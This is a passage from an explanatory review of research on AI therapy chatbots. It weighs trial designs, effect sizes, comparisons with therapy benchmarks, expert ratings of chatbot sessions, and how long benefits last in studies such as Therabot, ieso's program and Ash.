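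The missing scores also make the size of the shortfall uncertain. The 1.15 comes from a statistical model that uses everyone's available scores. Among the 96 people who finished, those with AI feedback did 3.12 points worse after adjustment for starting scores, which is nearly the whole margin. Hlynsson and colleagues prefer the first figure because people who finish aren't representative of everyone who started, though the model can't fully make up for missing scores either. A further analysis based on the same model gave a probability of about 17% that AI feedback was worse by more than the margin, and 4% that it was better by that much.

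A more basic problem is that the trial did not show that feedback helped, so similar results from the two sources of feedback would not show that they work equally well. People who got feedback from either source finished 0.96 points worse than people who got none, with an interval from 4.69 points better to 6.60 points worse. People who took the course did finish 13.6 points better than the waitlist, a large effect of 1.23. This may be somewhat too high, because only 116 of the 220 people who took the course supplied a final score, compared with 37 of the 43 on the waitlist.

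So the course probably worked, but the trial gives no evidence that the feedback added anything. If the feedback added nothing, a therapist and an AI would get similar results however well or badly the AI wrote. Feedback may still have helped, since the interval includes a benefit larger than the margin and only 20 of the 44 self-help participants supplied a final score.

A much larger Japanese trial also compared an online course with and without automated feedback. In *Effect of AI-Based Natural Language Feedback on Engagement and Clinical Outcomes*, Sekizawa and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,187 adults to a six-week CBT course with automated sympathy and advice, the same course with neutral replies such as "Uh-huh", or a waitlist. The feedback came from older software that drew on 28,718 records from previous users. By the sixth week, just over 40% of the feedback group were still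 doing the weekly exercise, compared with about 30% of the neutral-reply group.

Depression did not improve more with feedback. Three months after the course, PHQ-9 scores averaged 7.4 with feedback, 7.2 without it and 7.9 on the waitlist, and none of the differences was significant. Similarly, McFadyen and colleagues found that people used Limbic Care more than a workbook but felt no better for it. But scores after the Japanese course were barely better than on the waitlist, so the trial may have tested feedback on a course that did little for its mostly mildly depressed participants.

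### Labels and checks

Before the Swedish trial began, 74% of the people screened found the course more credible when they imagined human rather than AI feedback. Outcomes did not follow this preference. People who were told that an AI wrote their feedback finished 0.73 points better than those who were told a human did, with an interval from 5.52 better to 4.06 worse. Neither the label nor the true source significantly affected how participants rated their alliance with whoever was writing to them.

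The labels were not very convincing, however. At the end, participants rated who they thought had written their feedback, from 0 (certainly an AI) to 100 (certainly a human). Those told it was a human averaged 46.5, slightly towards the AI end of the scale, while those told it was an AI averaged 26.5. People whose AI feedback was labelled as human averaged 35. Participants had reason to be suspicious, because Stockholm University's recruitment page had said that feedback would come from either a therapist or an AI. The announcement may also have discouraged people who dislike AI from signing up, and they are the most likely to react badly to an AI label.

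A licensed psychologist read every AI message before it went out and changed none of them, which is an encouraging sign of the drafts' quality. But 88 people could have received at most about 800 weekly messages, too few to rule out a dangerous error that occurs once in a thousand messages. The psychologist may also have checked less carefully after a long run of acceptable drafts. Hlynsson and colleagues caution that their results don't extend to AI feedback that nobody reviews.

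The researchers registered the trial on 9 April 2026, eight months after they started screening people, and the ISRCTN registry entry lists no protocol or analysis plan. Outsiders therefore can't confirm that the researchers chose the margin before seeing any data. Carlbring has also received fees from OpenAI, whose models wrote the feedback.

### A conversational program against NHS therapy

*Combining Artificial Intelligence and Human Support in Mental Health* (Palmer, Marshall and colleagues, 2025) studied a program that took over much more of the therapist's work. The six-module program for generalised anxiety came from ieso, a British company that also provides therapy for the NHS. It was largely a scripted chatbot that generated its own wording only in certain places.

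The participants, 299 UK adults, had up to nine weeks to use the program. A clinician assessed each of them first, and they could ask to see a clinician at any point. Research coordinators phoned every fortnight and sent reminders to people who fell behind.

There was no randomised control group. Palmer and colleagues instead drew on the records of NHS patients with the same main problem. Some had been waiting for treatment, some had typed CBT, in which a therapist and patient exchange live messages, and some had face-to-face CBT. To make the groups comparable, they used propensity matching. A propensity score is a person's estimated probability of being in the program group, given a set of known characteristics:

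propensity score = P(in the program | starting anxiety, starting depression, age, chronic physical illness)

The researchers calculated a score for every participant and every past patient, then paired each participant with the patient whose score was closest. One person in a pair might be older and the other more anxious, but the four characteristics should be about balanced across the groups as a whole.

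Matching does not reliably balance variables outside the formula. The program's users and the typed CBT patients started with almost identical GAD-7 scores, 12.5 and 12.6. But on a questionnaire about how much their problems disrupted work and social life, which the matching did not use, the program's users averaged 14.9 and the typed CBT patients 10.8, a gap of more than half a standard deviation.

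Other differences are harder to measure. About 70% of the program's users came through advertisements or a list of research volunteers, and they could earn up to £60 in vouchers. People who volunteer to try an app may be more enthusiastic about it than the average patient is about therapy. The face-to-face patients had their treatment between 2017 and 2021, years before the study. Randomisation would have guarded against all these differences, including any that nobody recorded.

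The margin was 1.8 points on the GAD-7. As in the Swedish trial, a positive shortfall means that people did worse with the software.

| Comparison | Fall with program | Fall with therapist | Shortfall (95% interval) | Non-inferior? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Intention-to-treat** | | | | |
| Face-to-face CBT | 5.4 | 6.0 | 0.6 (−0.2 to 1.4) | Yes |
| Typed CBT | 5.4 | 6.6 | 1.2 (0.4 to 2.0) | No |
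| **Per-protocol** | | | | |
| Face-to-face CBT | 7.4 | 6.4 | −1.0 (−1.9 to −0.1) | Yes |
| Typed CBT | 7.4 | 7.5 | 0.1 (−0.7 to 1.0) | Yes |

The intention-to-treat analysis includes all 299 participants, according to the methods and tables. The figure of 99 in the abstract is evidently a typo.

Palmer and colleagues describe the intention-to-treat result against typed CBT as approaching significance for non-inferiority. That is generous, because the whole interval lies above zero, which means typed CBT was significantly better than the program, though only by about a point.

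The margin was generous too. Patients on the waiting list improved by 1.9 points, so typed CBT appears to have added about 4.7 points. The margin allowed a program to lose up to 1.8 of those, more than a third of the benefit. However, both kinds of human therapy clearly did better than waiting, which gives this study some of the assay sensitivity that the Swedish trial lacked.

The per-protocol results look better for the program, probably in part because its users had to meet stricter criteria to be included. They had to reach the fourth module and fill in the final questionnaires, which 57% did. Face-to-face patients qualified with as few as two sessions, and 85% of the matched group stayed in the analysis. Typed CBT patients had to complete treatment, and 77% stayed in the analysis. Uneven dropout can bias a trial in the same way.

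The company built the program, ran the study and employed most of the researchers. But it also runs the typed CBT service that had better results, so it had less reason than most developers to choose a weak comparison treatment. It registered the study in advance, and Palmer and colleagues call for a randomised trial to confirm the results.

The result reflects the combined effect of the software and its human support. For a companion study, *Acceptability of a Conversational Agent–Led Digital Program for Anxiety*, Papiernik, Dzula and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 of the same participants after they had used the program. Human involvement helped people feel supported, and they were frustrated when the chatbot misunderstood them. More people might have given up without the phone calls, but this wasn't tested because no group used the program without human support.

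### The clinician time saved

Clinicians in the ieso study spent an average of 97 minutes in sessions with each participant. The first assessment took 66 of those minutes. The rest was spent on review appointments, which few people needed, and a closing appointment, which 173 of the 299 participants took up.

Palmer and colleagues compare this with a typical UK course of treatment for generalised anxiety, which has about eight appointments of 45 to 60 minutes and takes roughly four times as long. In their abstract they report a larger saving, "up to 8 times", based on a worldwide average of about 15 appointments.

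The 1.6 hours excludes work between sessions, such as following up worrying scores, and all of the coordinators' time. Four ten-minute calls from a coordinator, for instance, would add 40 minutes per person, though coordinators don't need a therapist's training.

Even so, the program could treat many more people in the same clinician time. If a course of therapy takes seven hours, 100 clinician hours would treat about 14 people, compared with about 62 on the program. If the matched comparison is right, a service with a long waiting list could relieve more anxiety overall with the program, even though each patient might do slightly better with a therapist.

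It isn't clear how much of the usual 20 minutes a week AI-written feedback saved, because Hlynsson and colleagues don't report how long the psychologist spent checking each draft.

### Chatbots between therapy sessions

A chatbot can also help patients practise between sessions while the therapist does the same job. Habicht, Dina and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI–Enabled Therapy Support Tool for Improved Clinical Outcomes and Patient Engagement*, studied 244 patients in online CBT groups at five NHS services. Therapists offered every patient Limbic Care, a chatbot running on GPT-4, for exercises between sessions. The 150 who took it up attended more sessions than the 94 who used ordinary worksheets. Their recovery rate was 25 percentage points higher and their dropout rate 23 points lower.

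Patients chose between the app and worksheets themselves, so the more committed ones may have picked the app. In an invented example, committed patients recover 70% of the time and others 25%, whichever they use for homework. If 80% of app users are committed but only 25% of worksheet users are, the recovery rates are 61% and 36%. That matches the study's 25-point gap even though the app in the example works no better than worksheets. Only strong selection could explain the whole gap, so the app may well have helped somewhat, but the study can't show how much.

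Habicht and colleagues also found that patients who completed more exercises in the app did better. Causation could run in the other direction, since patients who quit therapy after two sessions have little time to complete exercises. By the sixth week, only 19% of app users were still doing the exercises. Most of the researchers worked for Limbic, and they too recommend a randomised trial.

*Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care* (Tulbure, Spătaru and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller pilot at a Romanian university. Nineteen students with mild to moderate symptoms started four weekly group sessions based on CBT, and could use a chatbot running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet between sessions. Seventeen completed the program. Their anxiety fell from 10.2 to 7.2 on the GAD-7, but their depression did not change significantly.

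The study had no control group, so the fall in anxiety could have come from the group sessions, the chatbot or the passage of time. The chatbot is perhaps the least likely cause, because the typical student had three conversations with it and sent 15 messages in about a month. The median student was active on 23 days, which Tulbure and colleagues call substantial engagement, but the small number of messages suggests that students often opened the program without writing anything.

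The students' comments afterwards are the more useful part of the pilot. Some valued having the chatbot late at night, and some found it easier to open up to than a room of people they barely knew. Others found it repetitive and impersonal, and one stopped using it for that reason. Students tended to prefer the group. One who liked the chatbot added that "the group meetings helped me much more", because admitting to a problem in front of other people had been calming. To find out whether the chatbot adds anything to those meetings, researchers would need to randomly assign groups to receive either the chatbot or worksheets.

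## Can chatbot results be compared with published results for face-to-face therapy?

Few trials have compared chatbots with therapists directly, so most claims that the two work equally well rest on comparing results from separate studies. These comparisons are often unfair because the studies used different types of control group or recruited people with different levels of distress. Among studies with the same type of control group, the best-known chatbot trial found an effect close to the average for therapy, but the average effect for chatbots is well below it. Chatbot trials also tend to recruit people with milder symptoms, which could explain part of that gap.

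### The claim that chatbots match therapy

When Dartmouth announced the Therabot results, Jacobson said users' symptoms had improved about as much as those of outpatients who get "gold-standard cognitive therapy". He also said their six hours with Therabot were equivalent to about eight therapy sessions. Users reported a therapeutic alliance as strong as the one patients report with human therapists. Jacobson said that nothing can replace in-person care, but that the United States has only one provider for every 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety.

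In *Are Therapy Chatbots Effective for Depression and Anxiety?*, Campbell compares Therabot's effect sizes with published figures for psychotherapy and antidepressants. Therabot's effect on depression was 0.85 after four weeks and 0.90 after eight. The therapy figures are 0.85, from a 1980 review, and 0.97, from a 2006 review of short-term psychodynamic therapy. The antidepressant figure is 0.31. Campbell writes that Therabot's effects "approach or match" those of first-line psychotherapy and exceed those usually reported for common antidepressants. But control groups in antidepressant trials take a placebo pill, while Therabot's control group only waited, so the gap between 0.31 and 0.90 is weak evidence of which treatment works better. Campbell wants other trials to repeat the Therabot result before clinicians consider chatbots as a first treatment.

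### What therapy achieves in trials

The analysis by Cuijpers and colleagues, which pooled 333 trials of therapy for depression, is a much better benchmark than a review from 1980. The estimated effect of therapy differed by type of control group. Cuijpers and colleagues also estimated how many people responded to treatment, meaning that their symptom scores fell by at least half. They counted anyone missing from a trial's results as not responding.

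| Therapy trials | Effect on depression | Responded with therapy | Responded in control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.77 | 39% | 17% |
| Against a waitlist | 0.95 | 42% | 16% |
| Against usual care | 0.63 | 36% | 19% |
| Low risk of bias only | 0.62 | – | – |
| All, adjusted for publication bias | 0.43 | – | – |

Out of every 100 people who got therapy, about 39 responded, 22 more than would have in a control group, and 61 did not. Therabot's 51% is an average fall in symptoms, while the 39% is the share of people whose symptoms fell by at least half, so the two can't be compared directly. A few users who recover completely can raise the average without any more people responding.

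The benchmark also covers more than face-to-face therapy. Only 38% of the trials studied individual therapy, 32% studied group therapy and 22% studied guided self-help, in which people work through a book or online course with some human support. The average treatment had 8.7 sessions. Cuijpers and colleagues left out treatments with no human support, so their averages include nothing like a chatbot used alone.

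Their review does not cover active controls, but *Exploring the efficacy of psychotherapies for depression* does. It reports 4,281 meta-analyses, covering every reasonable combination of inclusion criteria and statistical methods. Most found small to medium effects. Effects were larger against waitlists than against usual care or an attention placebo, which gives people a similar amount of contact without the therapy. A therapy benchmark of 0.85 or 0.95 is therefore at the high end, and a reviewer could make chatbots look weak or strong by choosing which defensible therapy figure to compare them with.

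Long-term results are harder to establish. Cuijpers (2026), in *Efficacy of psychotherapies for mental disorders*, says more than 1,000 trials show that psychotherapies are effective for many disorders, with lasting benefits. But Voderholzer, Barton and colleagues (2024), in *Enduring effects of psychotherapy, antidepressants and their combination for depression*, think researchers have paid too little attention to what happens after treatment for depression ends. For depression around the time of birth, *Psychological treatment of perinatal depression* reports an effect size of 0.40 (confidence interval 0.17 to 0.63) across 14 studies at the follow-up closest to a year. Only four studies followed women for 13 to 24 months, and their combined effect was not statistically significant.

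### Online courses with and without a therapist

Online courses may be a better yardstick for chatbots than a therapist's office. Harrer, Miguel and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of digital interventions for eight mental disorders*, pooled 168 trials with 22,144 adults whose diagnosis an interview had confirmed. Most of the treatments ran on the web or a computer. Compared with inactive controls, such as waitlists and usual care, the average effects were:

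- 0.62 for depression
- 0.80 for generalised anxiety
- 0.84 for social anxiety
- 1.05 for panic disorder

The figure for generalised anxiety comes from only 933 people, but it is close to Therabot's 0.84 for the same condition. If 0.84 is enough to show that Therabot works as well as therapy, the same reasoning applies to many older online courses, most of which could not converse with users.

Harrer and colleagues call a treatment guided if trained people give therapeutic support or feedback on the content. A chatbot without this support would be unguided, even if it writes a lot of feedback itself. The evidence is better for guided treatment. Treatment guidelines for depression recommend digital programs as part of guided self-help, particularly for milder symptoms, and Harrer and colleagues say unguided programs most need better trials.

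They also cite evidence that digital treatment is no less effective than face-to-face treatment for several disorders, provided patients are willing to try it. A trial can only randomise people who would accept either treatment, so it is weak evidence about someone who wants a therapist but gets an app because the waiting list is long. Depending on the disorder, people were also 1.13 to 2.66 times as likely to drop out of the digital treatment as out of the control group.

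The results of the online courses don't automatically apply to generative chatbots, because the courses had a fixed sequence of lessons and their content did not change with each user's wording. A chatbot that delivers the same CBT might still do as well or better.

### Two equal treatments with different effect sizes

Suppose a chatbot and a course of therapy work equally well, each lowering the average PHQ-9 score from 15 to 8, with a standard deviation of 5. The chatbot trial's control group is on a waitlist, and its average falls to 12. The therapy trial's control group receives usual care, and its average falls to 10.5.

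chatbot: (12 − 8) ÷ 5 = 0.8

therapy: (10.5 − 8) ÷ 5 = 0.5

The chatbot looks much better only because its control group did worse. The example is realistic. Cuijpers and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which people in usual care ended up 0.29 standard deviations better off than people on waitlists, with an interval of 0.14 to 0.45. They point out that this is about the same as the difference between antidepressants and a placebo.

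A researcher can correct for the mismatch by adding the missing step:

chatbot against therapy = (chatbot against waitlist) − (therapy against usual care) − (usual care against waitlist)

0.8 − 0.5 − 0.29 = 0.01

This comparison is indirect, and each step adds uncertainty. The chatbot would come out 0.16 better than therapy if usual care were only 0.14 better than waiting, but 0.15 worse if usual care were 0.45 better than waiting. With 100 people in each group of both trials, the 95% interval for the whole comparison would run from about 0.4 in favour of therapy to 0.4 in favour of the chatbot.

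The calculation also assumes that the people in the two trials were similar enough for usual care to have helped them equally, an assumption statisticians call transitivity. This can easily fail, because improvement in control groups varies with how severe people's symptoms are and when they are measured. In digital depression trials lasting up to eight weeks, *Time-Dependent Changes in Depressive Symptoms Among Control Participants* reports that scores improved by 0.57 in control groups with severe symptoms but only 0.12 in those with mild ones. Usual-care groups improved by 0.39 within eight weeks and by 0.65 when measured after 9 to 24 weeks.

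Therabot and the therapy benchmark match on some of the things that matter:

| What must match | Why it matters | Therabot trial | Therapy trials pooled by Cuijpers and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | People improve less on a waitlist than in usual care | Waitlist | Waitlist in 141 trials, usual care in 195 |
| Starting severity | People with few symptoms have little room to improve | Varied by condition | On average, about where moderate depression begins |
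| Diagnosis | Perinatal therapy trials found larger effects when they required one | Major depression, for the depression result | 56% of trials required only a high questionnaire score |
| Length | Control groups keep improving | Four and eight weeks | 8.7 sessions on average |
| Outcome measure | Two depression scales gave effects of 0.47 and 0.25 in the ChatMind trial | Self-report | Self-report and clinician-rated scales |
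| Recruitment | Volunteers for an app may differ from patients whom doctors refer | Online advertisements | Community only in 37% of trials, clinical referrals only in 24% |

### The comparisons that hold up

Therabot's effect on depression after eight weeks, 0.90, can be compared with the 0.95 for therapy because both were measured against a waitlist. The difference is only 0.05, but Therabot's figure comes from one trial. Even if all 210 participants had counted towards the depression result, the interval for the difference would run from about 0.35 in favour of therapy to 0.25 in favour of Therabot. The result is therefore consistent with Jacobson's claim, but also with Therabot falling short of therapy by more than the whole effect that many reviews find for chatbots.

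It also compares one of the most successful chatbot trials with the average therapy trial. Many individual therapy trials found effects above 0.95. Comparing averages is fairer, and chatbots do much worse on that comparison. Against waitlists, Yuan and colleagues found an effect on depression of 0.19, and Shao and colleagues found 0.41 in university students, both less than half the therapy figure. It is unclear how much of this gap comes from the chatbots, because students and health workers with mild symptoms would probably gain less from a therapist too.

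In trials at low risk of bias, Gong and colleagues found an effect of 0.78 for chatbots, compared with 0.62 for therapy, but the two figures are not directly comparable. Gong and colleagues used a divisor that makes their effects look larger. On the scale that Cuijpers and colleagues used, the 0.78 would be about 0.43 if the assumed correlation of 0.85 held in all four trials. The two teams also used different standards for "low risk".

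Chatbots are probably easiest to compare with other mental health apps, because people use both mostly on their own and the trials recruit similar participants. Campbell cites a 2024 review of 176 trials in which apps had an effect of 0.28 on depression and 0.26 on anxiety. The 2024 review of 18 chatbot trials found similar effects, so Campbell concludes that apps and chatbots are about equally effective. However, in the app review, the few apps with a chatbot had a larger effect on depression (0.53) than apps overall.

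Comparing chatbot results with published results for face-to-face therapy cannot replace a trial that randomly assigns people to a chatbot or a therapist. Tieu and colleagues identify the lack of comparison with traditional therapy as one of the main gaps across 14 reviews. In one of those reviews, only one of 13 studies used traditional therapy as the control.

### Does an alliance score mean the same with software?

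The Therabot team also compares the therapeutic alliance with that of human therapists, again using published scores. As evidence of a bond, Jacobson pointed out that users often started conversations themselves, sometimes in the middle of the night, and seemed to treat Therabot almost as a friend.

Alliance questionnaires were designed for relationships between two people. Suppose one item is "My therapist cares about me". Some users will give Therabot a low score because they think software can't care about anyone, however much the conversations helped. Others will give it a high score because its replies were kind. Two users with the same experience could therefore answer differently. Items about agreeing on goals probably transfer better, since a user can judge whether a chatbot stuck to the problem they wanted to work on.

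People may also expect different things from a chatbot and a therapist. Someone who expects a clumsy program may rate a sensible reply generously, while a patient who has waited months for a psychologist may be harder to please. Before comparing the averages, researchers would need to check for measurement invariance, which means that people with an equally strong alliance give the same answers whether they are rating a person or a program.

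Arthur Bran Herbener, a psychology researcher at Aarhus University in Denmark, considers it an open question whether warmth from a chatbot has the same clinical effect as warmth from a person (Dolan, 2026, *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions*). In the Swedish trial of written feedback, participants rated their alliance about equally whether an AI or a human had written to them. This could mean that the AI was as good at forming a relationship, or that participants were rating the online course as a whole, which was the same for everyone.

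Even a perfectly comparable alliance score would not show whether patients improve equally. If alliance and improvement had a correlation of 0.3, alliance would account for only 9% of the variation in improvement (0.3 squared). Improvement can also raise alliance scores, since people who already feel better tend to think well of whoever is helping them.

### Chatbot sessions scored by experts

Other studies have experts read what a chatbot wrote instead of measuring symptoms. Several use the Cognitive Therapy Scale, which supervisors use to judge whether a therapist is delivering CBT competently. It covers general skills, such as warmth and collaboration, and technical ones, such as helping a client question a belief. The maximum score is 66, and 40 is the usual threshold for competence.

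*Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models* (Herbener, Zachariae and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot with 65 students with mild to moderate distress, who each had one 30-minute CBT session. A second language model tracked the time and the conversation, and prompted the chatbot to move from getting acquainted to working on the problem and then to wrapping up. Trained graduate students scored the transcripts. The chatbot's adjusted average was 38.1, compared with 40.3 for human therapists in earlier studies, and it scored at least 40 in 30 of the 65 sessions. It did better than the humans on general skills but worse on technical ones, especially identifying a client's key beliefs and adapting the method to the person.

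The main result was that the chatbot did not differ significantly from therapists in the six best-conducted human studies, where the effect size was 0.08 in the therapists' favour. It was 0.52 in the chatbot's favour in five medium-quality studies, and 0.30 in the therapists' favour overall. These figures imply that the chatbot did far worse than therapists in the other six studies, by around 1.2 if each study counted equally. The chatbot's sessions were the same in every comparison, so its apparent skill depended on which therapists it was compared with. The raters also knew they were scoring an AI, and they used a scale designed for recordings, in which they could have heard tone of voice.

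A blinded study gave a less favourable result, though with a much older model. In the study, reported by Psychiatric News (2025), Acevedo and colleagues had ChatGPT-3.5 and a psychiatrist each hold a 45-minute typed session with a role-playing patient. Seventy-five mental health professionals read the transcripts without knowing that AI was involved; 43% rated the psychiatrist as very skilful and 16% rated ChatGPT that way. All the raters judged the same two sessions, so the result is less reliable than their number might suggest. A different psychiatrist, or the same one on another day, might have scored quite differently.

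Limbic's study had many more sessions. Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues (2026), in *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions*, randomly assigned 227 people to a session with an ordinary language model, the same model with Limbic's clinical software added, or a licensed CBT therapist. Twenty-two clinicians scored the transcripts blind. Models with Limbic's software scored higher than the therapists, and 43% higher than the same models without it.

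This is good evidence that software can produce a session that experts rate highly, but not that such sessions relieve symptoms. In Limbic's own randomised trial, app users improved no more than people with a workbook. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because the app may have changed since the trial and most people barely used it. But a high score for one session evidently doesn't guarantee a benefit over six weeks.

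Rollwage and colleagues also looked at 8,920 people who used the app in ordinary life. About 52% of those with the most exposure to the clinical software recovered, compared with 33% of those with less exposure. The software is most active during structured therapy sessions, so the people with the most exposure had also chosen to do the most therapy. Some of them were also seeing an NHS therapist. Motivation or the human therapist could account for some of the difference.

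### Ratings of single replies

In other studies, experts judge one reply at a time. Lamm and colleagues wrote messages from invented patients taking an online CBT course for persistent physical symptoms. Four psychologists and a language model, Llama 3.1, answered them, and 54 clinicians scored the replies from 1 to 5 without being told who wrote which.

| | AI | Psychologists |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 4.00 | 3.96 |
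| Helpfulness | 3.85 | 3.93 |
| Empathy | 4.31 | 4.08 |
| Following the treatment plan | 4.13 | 4.13 |

Empathy was the only measure with much of a gap, with an effect size of 0.42 in the AI's favour, but some clinicians commented that the AI's replies were generic, too empathetic at times and not challenging enough. The blinding was imperfect, since clinicians correctly identified 79% of the human replies and 63% of the AI ones. The study also used only five patient messages, and different messages might produce different results.

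In *When ELIZA meets therapists*, 830 lay readers generally rated ChatGPT's replies to written couple therapy scenarios above those of 13 therapists. They could rarely tell which were which.

*Alignment of Large Language Model Responses With Human Therapists in Motivational Interviewing* (Teferra, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared replies by GPT-4o mini with those of therapists in motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people find their own reasons to change a habit. The model wrote its own reply at each of 3,706 points where a therapist had replied in 154 recorded sessions. The study used no human ratings of the AI's replies. An automated score for how similar the two replies were in meaning averaged 0.29, where 1 is identical. Another, from software that scores how well a reply suits the conversation, averaged 0.72 out of 1.

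Those scores don't measure which reply was better. A therapist's next sentence is only one of many good options, so a model's reply could score low on similarity and still be helpful. The two scores were practically uncorrelated (−0.01), and Teferra and colleagues say that neither indicates clinical quality. The model's task was also easier than a therapist's. At each point it received the real conversation so far, which a human had kept on course, so its own earlier replies never affected what came next.

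Every study of single replies has the same limitation. Patients get better partly through what they do between messages, such as going to the party they were dreading, and someone rating a reply can't see whether they went. A reassuring reply may score well for empathy but make them less likely to go. Herbener told Dolan that scales for judging chatbots may need to cover sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users too readily, because challenging a client's beliefs is often part of what helps.

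Researchers can still use expert ratings to rule out incompetent or dangerous chatbots before trying them on patients. To learn whether a high rating predicts recovery, they could compare versions of a chatbot in a randomised trial, have experts rate the conversations, and check whether the higher-rated versions relieve symptoms more.

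## Do the benefits last outside trials, and do some users get worse?

Very few trials have checked whether a chatbot's benefits last for three months or more, and their results conflict. Studies of everyday use have no control groups, so they can't show how well chatbots work outside trials. Some users get worse, but researchers rarely count them, and nobody knows how often the chatbot is the cause.

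### How long trials follow people

Most trials stop measuring symptoms when the treatment ends, usually within eight weeks.

| Trial | Time with the chatbot | Last assessment after the start |
|---|---|---|
| Woebot against an ebook | 2 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Generative against scripted Woebot | 2 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Fido against a self-help book | 2 weeks | About 6 weeks |
| ChatMind against ChatGPT | 3 weeks | 3 weeks |
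| Limbic Care against a workbook | 6 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Therabot against a waitlist | 4 weeks, then optional use without prompts | 8 weeks |
| Woebot for adolescents | 12 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Kai against group therapy and a waitlist | 12 weeks | About 6 months |
| Rosie against a book club | 12 months | 12 months |

Two weeks is especially short for a trial that uses the PHQ-9, which covers symptoms over the past two weeks. Fitzpatrick and colleagues' final questionnaire therefore measured exactly the period in which students were trying out a new app. Longer trials don't always base their main analysis on the final scores. *Chatbot-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy in Adolescents With Depression and Anxiety* reports a 12-week pilot, but its main analysis used the scores from week four. Rosie had no effect on depression or anxiety after a year, but it gives health information rather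 than therapy.

That leaves the Kai trial as the best test of whether a therapy chatbot's benefit lasts. After allowing for starting scores, Kai users were about 2.1 points better off than the waitlist group on the GAD-7 at 12 weeks, and 2.3 points better off three months later. Their lead on the PHQ-9 stayed at about 2 points. This is encouraging, but 36% of the students had stopped answering by then, and the company's chief psychologist led the study.

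A 2024 meta-analysis by Zhong and colleagues found no substantial effect on depression or anxiety at three months, according to SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026). The benefit may fade, or too few people may have stayed in the trials for researchers to detect it. If an effect of 0.3 shrank to 0.2, a trial would need final scores from about 390 people per group to reliably detect the smaller effect.

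### Ash users over ten weeks

In *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed 305 US adults who used Ash, Slingshot AI's generative chatbot. The company trained Ash on therapy transcripts and other mental health material. The researchers recruited participants through Meta advertisements between May and September 2025. Participants had to score at least 10 on the PHQ-9 or the GAD-7, and the researchers excluded people with psychosis, severe addiction or active suicidal thoughts. The study had no control group.

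| Average score | Start (305 people) | 6 weeks (218 people) | 10 weeks (160 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9 | 15.5 | 10.8 | 10.2 |
| GAD-7 | 13.1 | 9.5 | 9.4 |

By week ten, the within-group changes were 0.93 for depression and 0.79 for anxiety. These are not directly comparable with Therabot's similar effect sizes, which measure differences from a waitlist group.

Some of Ash's users would have recovered anyway. Ash's users improved by 5.3 points on the PHQ-9, which is closer to the 4.2 points for Therabot's waitlist group over eight weeks than to the 7.9 points for Therabot's users. About a quarter of Ash users were also seeing a therapist, and more than a third were taking psychiatric medication.

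Regression to the mean will have contributed too, because the study admitted only people with high scores. Under the assumptions used earlier (a population average of 6 and a correlation of 0.7 between repeated scores), people who start at 15.5 would average about 12.6 the next time without treatment. That drop would be more than half of the improvement. The two explanations overlap, so their figures can't be added together.

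When users with worse symptoms quit an app, the average symptom score can improve even if nobody feels better. Suppose half of an app's users score 12 on a symptom scale, half score a more severe 18, and no one's score changes. The average is 15. If everyone who scores 18 quits, the average among those who remain is 12, which looks like a 3-point improvement.

Nearly half of Ash's participants didn't answer the questionnaire at ten weeks. Hull and colleagues found that those who stopped answering had similar starting and last recorded scores to those who continued, which makes such an extreme distortion unlikely. But if anyone got worse after their last questionnaire and then quit, the data wouldn't show it.

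The study's 305 participants include only people who returned at least one follow-up questionnaire. This leaves out the earliest quitters, such as someone who tried Ash for three days, disliked it and deleted it. Hull and colleagues call their approach "intent-to-treat", but a true intention-to-treat analysis would include that person.

The researchers acknowledge that recovery or a placebo effect could explain the results, but note that the improvement is larger than a published placebo effect of 0.28. That figure comes from a review of anxiety symptoms, so it can't be used to estimate how much of the improvement in depression was a placebo effect.

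Ash's users spent an average of nine hours with it, over 18 days. In the first two weeks 97% had at least one session, compared with 43% in weeks seven to ten. Hull and colleagues write that people who used it more improved more, but their detailed results are less clear. Across the whole sample, each extra day of use was associated with 0.15 points more improvement in depression on the PHQ-9. Time spent was not significantly linked to that improvement, and no measure of use was linked to anxiety.

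The researchers also divided users into groups by how much they had improved over the study. Among the 147 "non-responders", nearly half the sample, each extra day of use went with a PHQ-9 change that was 0.22 points worse. In the "improving" group, each extra day went with a change about 0.14 points better. The 0.37 points reported for that group is its difference from the non-responders. People may open the app more often when they feel bad, so these links don't show that Ash made anyone better or worse.

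Slingshot employs Hull and Zhang. A third author holds advisor shares in the company, and it helped fund the research of the fourth.

### Trial participants and ordinary users

People in trials often have more reason to keep using a chatbot than ordinary users do. Therabot sent its users daily prompts, Limbic paid people to fill in surveys, and Rosie's users earned money for each question. *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* puts the dropout rate for unguided digital programs at up to 96%.

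Ordinary use can be uneven. In *Real-World Engagement With a Generative AI Conversational Agent for Mental Health Support*, McAlister, Jewell and Huberty (2026) analysed 5,082 paying US customers of Mental, a commercial app aimed mainly at men. These customers averaged 11.8 sessions, but the median was three; 31% had only one session and 25% had ten or more. The analysis excluded nonpaying users, who made up about two-thirds of the app's US users and may well have used it less.

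McAlister and colleagues also report that users came back after 92.6% of sessions. Only 69% of users came back after their first session. The figure for all sessions is higher because heavy users account for most of it. Someone with 100 sessions contributes 99 returns, while someone who leaves after one session contributes a single failure to return.

Satisfaction averaged 4.5 out of 5, but users rated only 58% of sessions. They usually returned even after giving the lowest rating, so frequent use doesn't necessarily mean the chatbot is helping. McAlister and colleagues say some people may rely on it too much. The study did not measure symptoms before and after use.

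Enthusiasm beforehand doesn't guarantee use either. *Supporting Student Mental Health With the Safespace Generative AI Chatbot* (Pinna, Galletta and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Swiss university's counselling office offered the chatbot to 100 students in spring 2024. Forty-seven accepted and 42 completed the first survey. Of those 42, 27 expected the chatbot to help and 39 trusted its privacy safeguards. Only 20 used it enough to be analysed, and six completed the follow-up survey, far too few to show whether symptoms changed.

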